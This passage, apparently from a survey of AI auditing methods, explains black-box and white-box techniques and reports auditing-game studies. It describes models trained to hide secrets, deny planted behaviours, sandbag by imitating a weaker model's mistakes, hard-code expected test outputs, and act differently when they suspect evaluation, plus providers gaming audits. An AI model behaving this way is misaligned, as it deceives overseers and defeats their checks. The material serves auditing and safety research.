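If the models were the same, the test's value would be zero apart from chance. To see how large a value chance could produce, the auditor repeatedly mixes the two collections of answers, divides them again at random and recalculates the value. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The providers weren't necessarily dishonest, since they may have modified the models for legitimate reasons.

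Other researchers had less success with the same test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, its intended false-alarm rate. Differences in the software used to run a model could also produce false results.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time. If the service in the example did this for one query in ten, it would answer "yes" 78% of the time, and the test statistic would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different test, designed for such providers. For each prompt, the test ranks one answer from the service among many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

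That test requires a reference model that the auditor can run without restriction. This is practical for models with published weights, but for a closed model the provider would have to supply the reference model, and the auditor would have to trust it.

### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can tie a provider to one model without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the provider can't feasibly find a different model that matches it. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider can then use them to prove to the auditor that the committed model has a certain accuracy or parity gap on the audit data, and later to prove to each customer that their decision came from the same model.

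*FairProof* (2024) describes a system for neural networks in which the provider publicly commits to the model's weights and proves that it computed the fairness certificate correctly. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to any classifier that computes a score and compares it with a threshold, as long as there is a method for proving that the classifier's individual outputs were computed correctly.

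A proof that a model meets a standard on the audit data doesn't show that it will do so for future applicants. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that if a provider knows the audit data before it commits to a model, the model can meet the standard in the audit and fall far short of it in use. They found that six of nine recently published schemes were at least partly vulnerable. The provider should therefore commit to its model first, and the auditor should then draw data that the provider hasn't seen, even in an earlier audit.

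If the auditor follows this order and customers check their proofs, the company in Yan and Zhang's example can't switch to another model that fits the audit answers. The auditor no longer has to query half the population to rule out a switch, and about 24 random queries are again enough for an estimate within 25 points.

This protection needs the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of computation, since the provider must produce a proof for every decision as well as for the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also note that regulation doesn't currently support zero-knowledge proofs. The commitment must cover everything that affects the outcome. If the lender committed only to its scoring formula and ran the postcode rule afterwards in a separate program, every proof about the formula would be valid, but the lender would still refuse the night-time applicants.

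## How do auditors examine a model from the inside?

An auditor with white-box access can investigate how a model reaches its decisions by recording its activations as it runs, or by changing them and seeing what happens to the output. A cryptographic proof can show that a lender uses one fixed model for everybody, but it can't show how the model decides.

Recorded activations show only correlations. Suppose the lender's network had a second unit that computed the same thing as h, the unit that carries the hidden rule, but had zero weight in the score. The recordings of the two units would be identical. To find out which causes the refusals, the auditor has to set each activation to 0 in turn and run the network again. Only the change to h gets a well-paid applicant approved.

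Most large language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own list of activations, often several thousand long, and each layer adds its results to the values in that list. Most of the methods below work on this list at a single layer, written here as *a*.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. The auditor runs the model on texts with known labels, such as test questions and real requests, and records a for each. Software then fits weights w and a constant b so that

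p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. Here w·a means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the probe also works on texts that played no part in fitting it, a weighted sum of the activations can distinguish the two kinds of text.

Probes are useful when asking a model a question would influence its answer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether something looks like a test may itself suggest that it is one. A probe avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't ask the model anything.

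A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe on the lender's network could tell with perfect accuracy whether an application arrived at night, even though the hour matters only for applicants from one postcode. The probe may also be detecting something else that differs between the two sets of texts. Heidari and colleagues cite Devbunova's warning that prompt format can mislead probes for evaluation awareness. If all the test questions were multiple-choice and none of the real requests were, the probe might only detect multiple-choice questions. The auditor could check by trying it on tests without answer options. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

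### The logit lens

The logit lens takes W, the table of weights that a language model's last layer uses to score tokens, and applies it to activations from an earlier layer:

z = W a

The auditor then looks at the tokens with the highest scores. In one of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hint at a secret word, the activations in a middle layer might give "gold" one of the highest scores, even though the model never writes the word.

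A word's high rank at an intermediate layer doesn't show that the model was about to write it, since later layers can reverse the ranking. A word can also rank high because the prompt is about something related. An early layer may contain something of interest even if applying W to its activations produces nonsense, because training fitted W to the activations of the last layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

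A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

f = max(0, E a + c)

â = D f + d

The first line computes features from the activations, and the second approximately reconstructs the activations from those features. Training adjusts E, c, D and d to make â close to a, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most features at zero. To interpret a feature, the auditor collects the texts on which it is most active and usually has a language model write a description.

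When a feature is active, a certain pattern is present in the model's activations, but the feature's description may be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "refused loans" might respond to any letter that begins with "We regret". In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) treat automatically generated descriptions as hypotheses to test on new examples and by intervening in the model.

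The features may also leave out what the auditor is looking for. Wu and Che trained sparse dictionaries of 65,536 features on groups of four language models. The dictionaries left between 31% and 53% of the variance in the models' activations unexplained. If a behaviour depends on the unexplained part, no list of features will reveal it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They give it a prompt containing a question and some placeholder question marks, and add the recorded activations at the placeholders. If v is a recorded list of activations and u is the oracle's own list at that position, the new list is

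u′ = u + |u| v / |v|

where |u| is the length of u. The rescaling gives the recorded activations the same overall size as the oracle's own.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions that the other model received. In others, it classifies the text that produced the activations, for instance by whether a film review was positive, or predicts the words before or after that text. Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on fine-tuned models that were not used in training. One model had learned to help users guess the word "tree" without writing it. The auditor recorded the model's activations as it began to reply, and the oracle named both the game and the secret word.

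A correct answer shows that the activations contained the information, but a fluent answer may be a guess. On 20 models with secret words, the oracle was right only 21% of the time in the main comparison. To check an answer, an auditor can ask the oracle the same question about activations from a similar model without the secret. If the answer is the same, it probably comes from the oracle or the prompt.

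Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examine a model's activations with two language models and no prepared questions. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

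### Gradients

Gradient attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. The software computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and often multiplies it by the input's value or by its difference from some reference value:

contribution of xᵢ ≈ xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

For a language model, the inputs are the numbers that represent each token, and the output may be the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

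Gradients fall between recording and intervening, because they predict the effect of a very small change without making it. The prediction can be wrong for a larger change, as the lender's model shows. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and ten years in work who applies at night from the hidden postcode has log-odds of 5 − 100 = −95. The formula assigns 6 to income, 3 to employment, −100 to the hour and −100 to the postcode. The last two add up to −200, twice the actual penalty, because changing either the hour or the postcode removes the whole penalty. For a daytime applicant from another postcode, the gradients do not reveal the rule at all.

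Gradients still have an advantage over methods that only display what the activations contain. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each prompt listed ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. Gradient scores tended to be higher for the fields that affected the decision. The results of most other methods, including the logit lens, depended mainly on the fields in the prompt and their values. An auditor could therefore find "red" in the activations and wrongly conclude that the car's colour affected the decision.

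### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a cause by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The auditor needs two inputs that give different outputs. For the lender, run A could be a well-paid applicant at noon and run B the same applicant at night, both from the hidden postcode. The auditor records the activations in run A, starts run B again with one of them replaced by its value from run A, and measures how much of the difference disappears:

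effect = (y_patched − y_B) / (y_A − y_B)

Copying h from run A into run B raises the log-odds in run B from −95 to 5. The effect is (5 + 95) / (5 + 95) = 1, so h accounts for the whole difference between these two runs. In a 2020 study, Vig and colleagues used a related method to trace gender bias through individual parts of a language model (cited in Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*).

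The result applies only to the two runs compared, and another pair might depend on different units. A unit may also matter even if patching it has little effect, because other units may perform the same function. Suppose the lender's network had two copies of h, each of which subtracted 100. The applicant's log-odds at night would be −195, and patching either copy would raise them only to −95. If the auditor looked only at the decisions, neither copy would seem to matter, but patching both would get the loan approved.

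Testing every unit separately takes one run per unit, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the difference between the two recordings by the gradient:

estimated change in y ≈ (a_A − a_B) · ∂y/∂a

For h, this gives (0 − 1) × (−100) = 100, which is exact because the score depends linearly on h. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the gradient with numbers calculated by fixed rules for dividing each unit's output among its inputs. These can be more reliable where the network's response is nonlinear. Both methods only estimate the effect of patching, so the auditor should confirm the highest-scoring units by actually patching them.

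### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing looks for a chain of steps that leads from the input to the output. Since individual units are hard to read, researchers first train transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a layer does to its input. The software runs the model with these stand-ins on one prompt and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones:

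contribution of feature i to feature j = (activation of i) × (weight from i to j)

After removing the small contributions, the auditor is left with a diagram. For the refused night-time applicant, it would show *night* and *postcode* each adding 1 to the sum that determines h, and h subtracting 100 from the score.

The diagram describes the stand-ins' calculation on a single prompt. The stand-ins don't reproduce the layers perfectly, and the model may handle another prompt differently, so the diagram may not show the model's general method. The auditor can test a step by suppressing the corresponding feature in the original model. If the output doesn't change as the diagram predicts, that part of the diagram is wrong or incomplete.

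### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to some concept. In the simplest method, the auditor runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averages the activations for each set and subtracts:

v = mean(a on set 1) − mean(a on set 2)

The auditor then adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model is working on something else:

a′ = a + λv

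If the output changes steadily with λ, moving the activations in this direction affects the output. But the direction may include more than the auditor's label suggests. For example, *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes vectors that Anthropic made from stories about characters with particular emotions. The model took more destructive actions when steered towards positive emotions and fewer when steered towards negative ones.

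### A bias audit with steering vectors

Cyberey and colleagues used steering to test language models for bias in four simulated tasks: convicting defendants, scoring credit, admitting students and answering medical questions. They used openly available models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, including some specialised in law, finance or medicine.

For the credit task, the researchers turned 1,000 profiles of German bank customers into text. Each model had to answer "Good" or "Bad", and they recorded the probability it gave to "Bad". They required that an applicant's gender make no difference to the answer. In the black-box test, they wrote "female" or "male" on the profile and compared the average probabilities. In the white-box test, they wrote "unknown" and changed the model's activations instead.

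To find the gender direction, the researchers ran each model on sentences that contained gender stereotypes but had nothing to do with credit. They weighted each sentence by how much more probability the model assigned to one gender than the other, so the method relies on the model's own associations instead of human labels. This gave a candidate direction for every layer, and they used a second set of sentences to choose one.

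Before steering, they removed any gender signal already present. If v̂ is the direction with a length of 1 and a₀ is the average of the activations on neutral sentences, the existing signal is

ρ = (a − a₀) · v̂

and the steered activations are

a′ = a − ρv̂ + λv

where v is a rescaled version of v̂. Suppose there are only two activations, with a = (3, 5), a₀ = (1, 2) and v̂ = (1, 0). Then ρ = 2, and removing the signal gives (1, 5). If v = (6, 0), steering with λ = 0.5 gives (4, 5). The second activation stays the same throughout.

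The researchers varied λ from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, in steps of 0.2. They fitted a straight line to the resulting probabilities and used its slope as the bias score. If the probability of "Bad" fell steadily from 45% at −1 to 35% at 1, the slope would be −5 percentage points per unit of λ. The auditor would choose how close to zero the slope must be for a model to pass.

With Llama-3.1-8B, writing "female" instead of "male" lowered the probability of a bad rating by 0.69 points, while the steering slope was −5.11. Both results favour women, but an auditor who ran only the black-box test could conclude that gender hardly matters.

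The two figures are in different units, however. The first compares two versions of a profile, while the second is a slope, the change per unit of λ, and its size depends on how the researchers scaled the vector. They based the scale on how strongly each model associated their sample sentences with either gender, and they acknowledge that this sample may not represent the inputs in a real audit. The slope is good evidence that the gender direction affects the answers, but not that real applicants will experience a gap of 5 points.

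### Checking the steering result

Cyberey and colleagues checked the credit result with another black-box test. They left out the gender and added first names, chosen by the share of US babies with each name who were registered as girls. A name's position along the steering direction correlated with that share at 0.7 to 0.82, so the direction did reflect which names people give to girls and boys. When the researchers compared only the most exclusively male and female names, Llama-3.1-8B's gap widened from 0.69 to 4.26 points, close to the steering result. A model specialised in finance favoured men by 1.10 points when the gender was stated but women by 1.84 points when names were used, and its steering result also favoured women.

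This check shows that a bias the first black-box test almost missed can affect answers to ordinary text, and that a better black-box test could find it. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the choice of names and fell to 1.26 points when the researchers added names that were at least 90% male or female. Names that only one gender uses may also differ from others in age or origin, which could explain some of the effect.

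A second check found the direction using a different set of texts. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −4.82, close to the original −5.11, but for Ministral-8B it shrank from −2.36 to −0.93.

The third check looked at whether steering had disturbed the way the model used other information. The researchers calculated the Sobol' index of each item on the credit form:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

This is the share of the variation in the answers that xᵢ explains by itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any mention of gender and 0.34 with steering. Among the five most important items for each model, steering never changed an index by more than 0.01, while adding names changed one by 0.07. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, which isn't quite true of this data. It also can't detect a change in something that isn't on the form, such as the model's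 overall strictness.

The court task gave more contradictory results. The models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a sentence the defendant had said. The researchers varied the dialect of the sentence, stated the defendant's race, or steered the activations with either of two vectors for race. Positive scores in the table mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect varied | Race stated | Steering, vector from dialect texts | Steering, vector from texts about identity |
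|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two black-box tests disagreed widely, while the steering scores always had the same sign. They suggest that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in the dataset. Black-box testing still found substantial bias when the prompt stated the defendant's race, with every model convicting White defendants much more often. The steering scores varied in size. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, they differed by a factor of four, and the two vectors came from different layers.

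Steering can also detect less bias than a black-box test. In the admissions task, stating race as well as giving a first name raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate for Black applicants by 3.18 points relative to White applicants, while the two steering scores were only 0.88 and 0.14. Agreement between two steering vectors shows that the method gives stable results, but both could miss the part of a concept that a particular prompt triggers. Steering also doesn't identify which words in an application cause the bias. To learn what will happen to applicants, an auditor still has to test realistic applications, though the steering result can suggest which ones to try.

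### Suppressing signs of evaluation awareness

Developers use the same technique to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, suppressed activations associated with fake or suspicious content. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used a probe to find the direction that represents test awareness in openly available models, then steered the models towards and away from it. The effect on safety differed from one model to another.

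Anthropic included such an experiment in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.) The researchers used contrasting texts to make steering vectors for concepts such as being tested and being monitored. They then compared the model's behaviour in alignment tests with and without these directions suppressed.

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that part of the system card, the model became more likely to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from operators. Its deception and its attempts to gain power or preserve itself changed little. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

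One explanation is that the model had been refusing some harmful requests because it recognised the tests, and would refuse fewer of them in real use. But the vectors may also have represented a more general suspicion, including of the user's intentions. Suppressing that would make the model more helpful to people with bad intentions even if it had never reacted to being tested. The results fit this second explanation fairly well, since cooperation with misuse rose while deception barely changed. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether the same vectors also change the model's answers to harmful requests from real use.

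The summary also reports that white-box methods found signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, and suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71% is more reliable evidence. That inference holds only if the methods detected most of the evaluation awareness.

Anthropic also used activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and diagrams from circuit tracing in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions of the model's activations revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These methods may become more important as models remark on testing more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of testing more often than any other recent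 Claude model. Anthropic said this made the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for what changed. The simplest method runs both on the same text and subtracts the activations:

δ = a_after − a_before

The auditor can study δ with a sparse autoencoder or give it to an activation oracle. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky financial advice and recorded the difference on an innocuous prompt. The oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning even though the prompt didn't mention it.

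A difference shows that fine-tuning affected the activations on that text, but it does not show that the change is harmful or influences the answer. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave unusually obvious traces, which would make the method look better in an experiment than it is in practice. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues made half of the fine-tuning data ordinary chat.

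Another method amplifies the difference between the two models' scores for each possible next token:

z = z_after + α (z_after − z_before)

If fine-tuning raised a token's score from 1 to 1.5 and α is 10, the amplified score is 6.5. Outputs that fine-tuning made slightly more likely then appear more often, so the auditor needs fewer samples to notice them. These outputs are weak evidence of how often the unamplified model would produce them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists this kind of amplification among its white-box investigations, along with comparisons of the model's internals during training.

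Auditors don't always have an earlier version of the model. A reference feature atlas, Wu and Che's proposal, compares a new model with a group of other models instead. The researchers first train one sparse dictionary on several models that process the same texts, and interpret its features once. To audit a new model, they run all the models on the same texts and calculate the dictionary's features f from the original group. They then fit only a table D that predicts the new model's activations from those features:

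â = D f

D shows which known features the new model uses strongly. The remainder,

r = a − D f

contains whatever the shared features couldn't reproduce. The auditor trains a second sparse autoencoder on r to find features that are missing from the group.

Wu and Che tested this on models from Mistral and Qwen, into which they had separately planted three behaviours: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move on small circles called epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six test runs, the planted feature ranked highest in the remainder. Intervening on these features reduced all the planted behaviours to zero. Wu and Che report that the matched controls also stayed at zero, but a rate of zero can't fall, so this check couldn't reveal damage to the model's other abilities.

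A feature in the remainder is unusual only relative to the chosen group of models. The atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's, so the remainder probably contained a lot of harmless material. Wu and Che found features in Qwen's remainder related to emergency powers and restrictions on the media during unrest. Steering along these features changed how the model framed political questions and how often it refused them, but didn't affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts, which suggests that the features do influence the model's answers. But nobody had planted this behaviour, so there was no known answer to check the finding against, and Wu and Che present it as a difference from four other models.

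### Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities

A model may fail a test even though it has the necessary ability, because it was trained to refuse or because the prompt didn't suit it. After the first test, an auditor who can fine-tune the model can try to bring the ability out by training it on a small set of good answers, then test it again on questions that weren't in the set. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so affects every input, whereas patching and steering affect only the runs in which the auditor applies them.

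If the score rises sharply after a little training, the first test underestimated what someone could get the model to do. This matters when outsiders can obtain the weights or the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Cyberey and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who found that altering a model's weights or activations can help predict how badly it might behave under the most effective prompts. An auditor can therefore learn something about the risk posed by prompts nobody has discovered yet.

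Auditors can easily mistake an ability that fine-tuning taught for one the model already had. Suppose a model answers 20% of chemistry questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70% after. If the fine-tuning examples contained the relevant chemistry, the model may have learned it from them. If they covered only history and showed the model answering instead of refusing, it must already have had most of the chemistry. The auditor can also fine-tune a model known to lack the ability on the same examples and see whether its score rises as much. If fine-tuning doesn't improve the score, the ability may still be there, since other examples or longer training might have worked.

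## Does inside access uncover more hidden behaviour than questioning?

Researchers can test auditing techniques with an auditing game, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often each technique leads an auditor to it. In most of the experiments below, the best black-box techniques found at least as much as the white-box ones. White-box access helped most when the model's answers revealed little about the planted behaviour.

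In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for one model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model not to admit this objective, which was to get high scores from the program that grades a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one successful technique was to inspect which sparse autoencoder features were active. The game showed that auditors can find an objective that a model conceals, but four teams and one model were too few to separate the effect of a team's access from skill or luck.

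People also can't replay a game once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with language models, which can play the same game many times because they start each one with no record of earlier attempts.

### Models that keep secrets

Besides their models that hint at a secret word without writing it, Cywiński and colleagues trained two other kinds of model to hide information. One receives an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in three sentences, but doesn't reveal it. The other has learned that its user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and fits its answers to that gender, but denies knowing it.

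The auditor in these games was a small language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and showed it one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one technique. The auditor had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the encoded instruction.

White-box techniques helped in most cases when the exchange was an ordinary request. The researchers then ran the same techniques on the original model, which had no secret. This did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mainly from the secret.

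The researchers also asked for the secret directly. The auditor found the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time by starting the model's reply for it or having it write the user's next message. White-box techniques helped less. A model can refuse a direct request without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain the secret. An auditor with white-box access still has to choose inputs that make the model use the secret.

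Almost every technique failed when the researchers asked directly for the secret word. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language.

Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, improved on the earlier white-box results. Karvonen and colleagues report that success rates rose from 52% to 59% on the encoded instruction and from 4% to 21% on the secret word. The oracle needed only one question, while the earlier techniques took up to four steps. It matched or beat the best black-box technique on two of the three tasks, but not on the encoded instruction, where black-box techniques had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

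In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported better white-box results on the secret word. They had fine-tuned those models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read from them. For the final version, they added about ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret.

### A benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers more kinds of behaviour. Each of its 56 main models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

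To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on documents describing fictional evaluations that had found it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used conversations with the admissions edited out, and the tougher version also trained models to avoid the original admissions.

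The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited and write that model's instructions, and it usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding raw text completion, prefilling or the ability to generate the user's message made almost no difference. When a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the same techniques and returned all the answers, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with prefilling, and no white-box tool did as well overall.

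Text completion may have succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well write something similar when it continues plain text. On document-trained models, text completion with varied prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against admitting the behaviour and 82.6% after the tougher training. The three techniques gained much less on the models trained on conversations. The training data would probably not contain thousands of documents describing a behaviour that emerged by accident.

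The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. The table compares the average success rate of five white-box tools with that of chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against admissions | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Tougher | −3.5 points |
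| Conversations | Tougher | −3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models with the milder training, which may partly explain why the tools did better on such models. The models in the last row were the hardest to audit. Nine of the study's twelve tools, including black-box ones, made the agent less successful on these models than it was with chat alone, and none raised its success by more than 2.1 points.

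Some tools still helped the agent find behaviours that it nearly always missed with chat alone. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion, when the second model wrote the prompts.

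No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. However, when these models generated the user's messages, the made-up users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

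A tool can produce evidence of a planted behaviour without helping the agent to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have. The agent then investigated these faults, and it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. It succeeded in 30.9%, slightly fewer than usual, when it had summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor described earlier. The summaries helped it find models that agreed with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it relied on them too much and questioned the models about a third as often as usual. It found models that cared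 strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

Even when the agent saw a relevant clue, it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

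This gap makes it harder to compare the two kinds of access. The best black-box tools included a second model that did much of the agent's work, and without it they were no better than chat. The white-box tools needed several rounds of filtering before their output was usable, and further work might improve these tools. AuditBench therefore measures how useful the current tools are, and each kind of access might reveal more with better ones.

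Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Harmless models among the suspects

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which one team of researchers built five models, only some of which were sandbagging, and another team had to work out which ones and on which tests. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. Each sandbagging model had a "password", a detail in the prompt that restored its full ability, so the builders could prove that it was underperforming.

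The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, then another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. They could compare each suspect with a small trusted model, Llama-3.1-8B, but not with the other suspects. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the builders had done | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
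|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it sandbag on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the trusted model, with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

To win, the auditors had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and each harmless one at most 50%, which probably led them to exaggerate. They classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second.

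Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar listed the trombones as one item and answered 8 instead of 11. The auditors found nothing suspicious and concluded that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. An automated analysis flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The auditors also distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, even though it was a copy of their own trusted model.

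Varying the prompts didn't separate sandbagging models from harmless ones either. The auditors expected the sandbagging models to improve more, but some harmless models improved as much as Cedar or more, even with prompts that had nothing to do with the task.

The probes, which the auditors had trained to distinguish activations on honest statements from activations on dishonest ones, came closer. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tests, and no other model's scores were as consistently high. The auditors didn't trust this result enough to act on it. They had some reason for caution, because double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, and the probe on Oak didn't respond even when the auditors told Oak to underperform. The tool-to-agent gap can therefore affect human auditors as well as automated ones.

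In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on one correct worked answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the auditors became almost certain it was sandbagging. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, so they wrongly cleared it. After the game, the researchers found that training on one worked hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, whereas the password restored only 13.

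Fine-tuning also improved some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so it remained under suspicion. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. They warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

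The rules let the builders train their models to evade black-box detection but not white-box detection, which may have made the probes look better than they would against a determined opponent. In a practice game where the builders made little effort to hide anything, black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models, raised some suspicion about the other and led to no false accusations.

### When asking would have been enough

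A white-box tool may seem to reveal hidden behaviour that the auditor could have learned about by questioning the model. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. If every refusal from the lender's model accurately included its postcode rule, an auditor who found the rule inside the network would learn nothing new about the model's decisions.

Zhong and colleagues put a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the queries and answers an auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If A is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y, then

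0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X.

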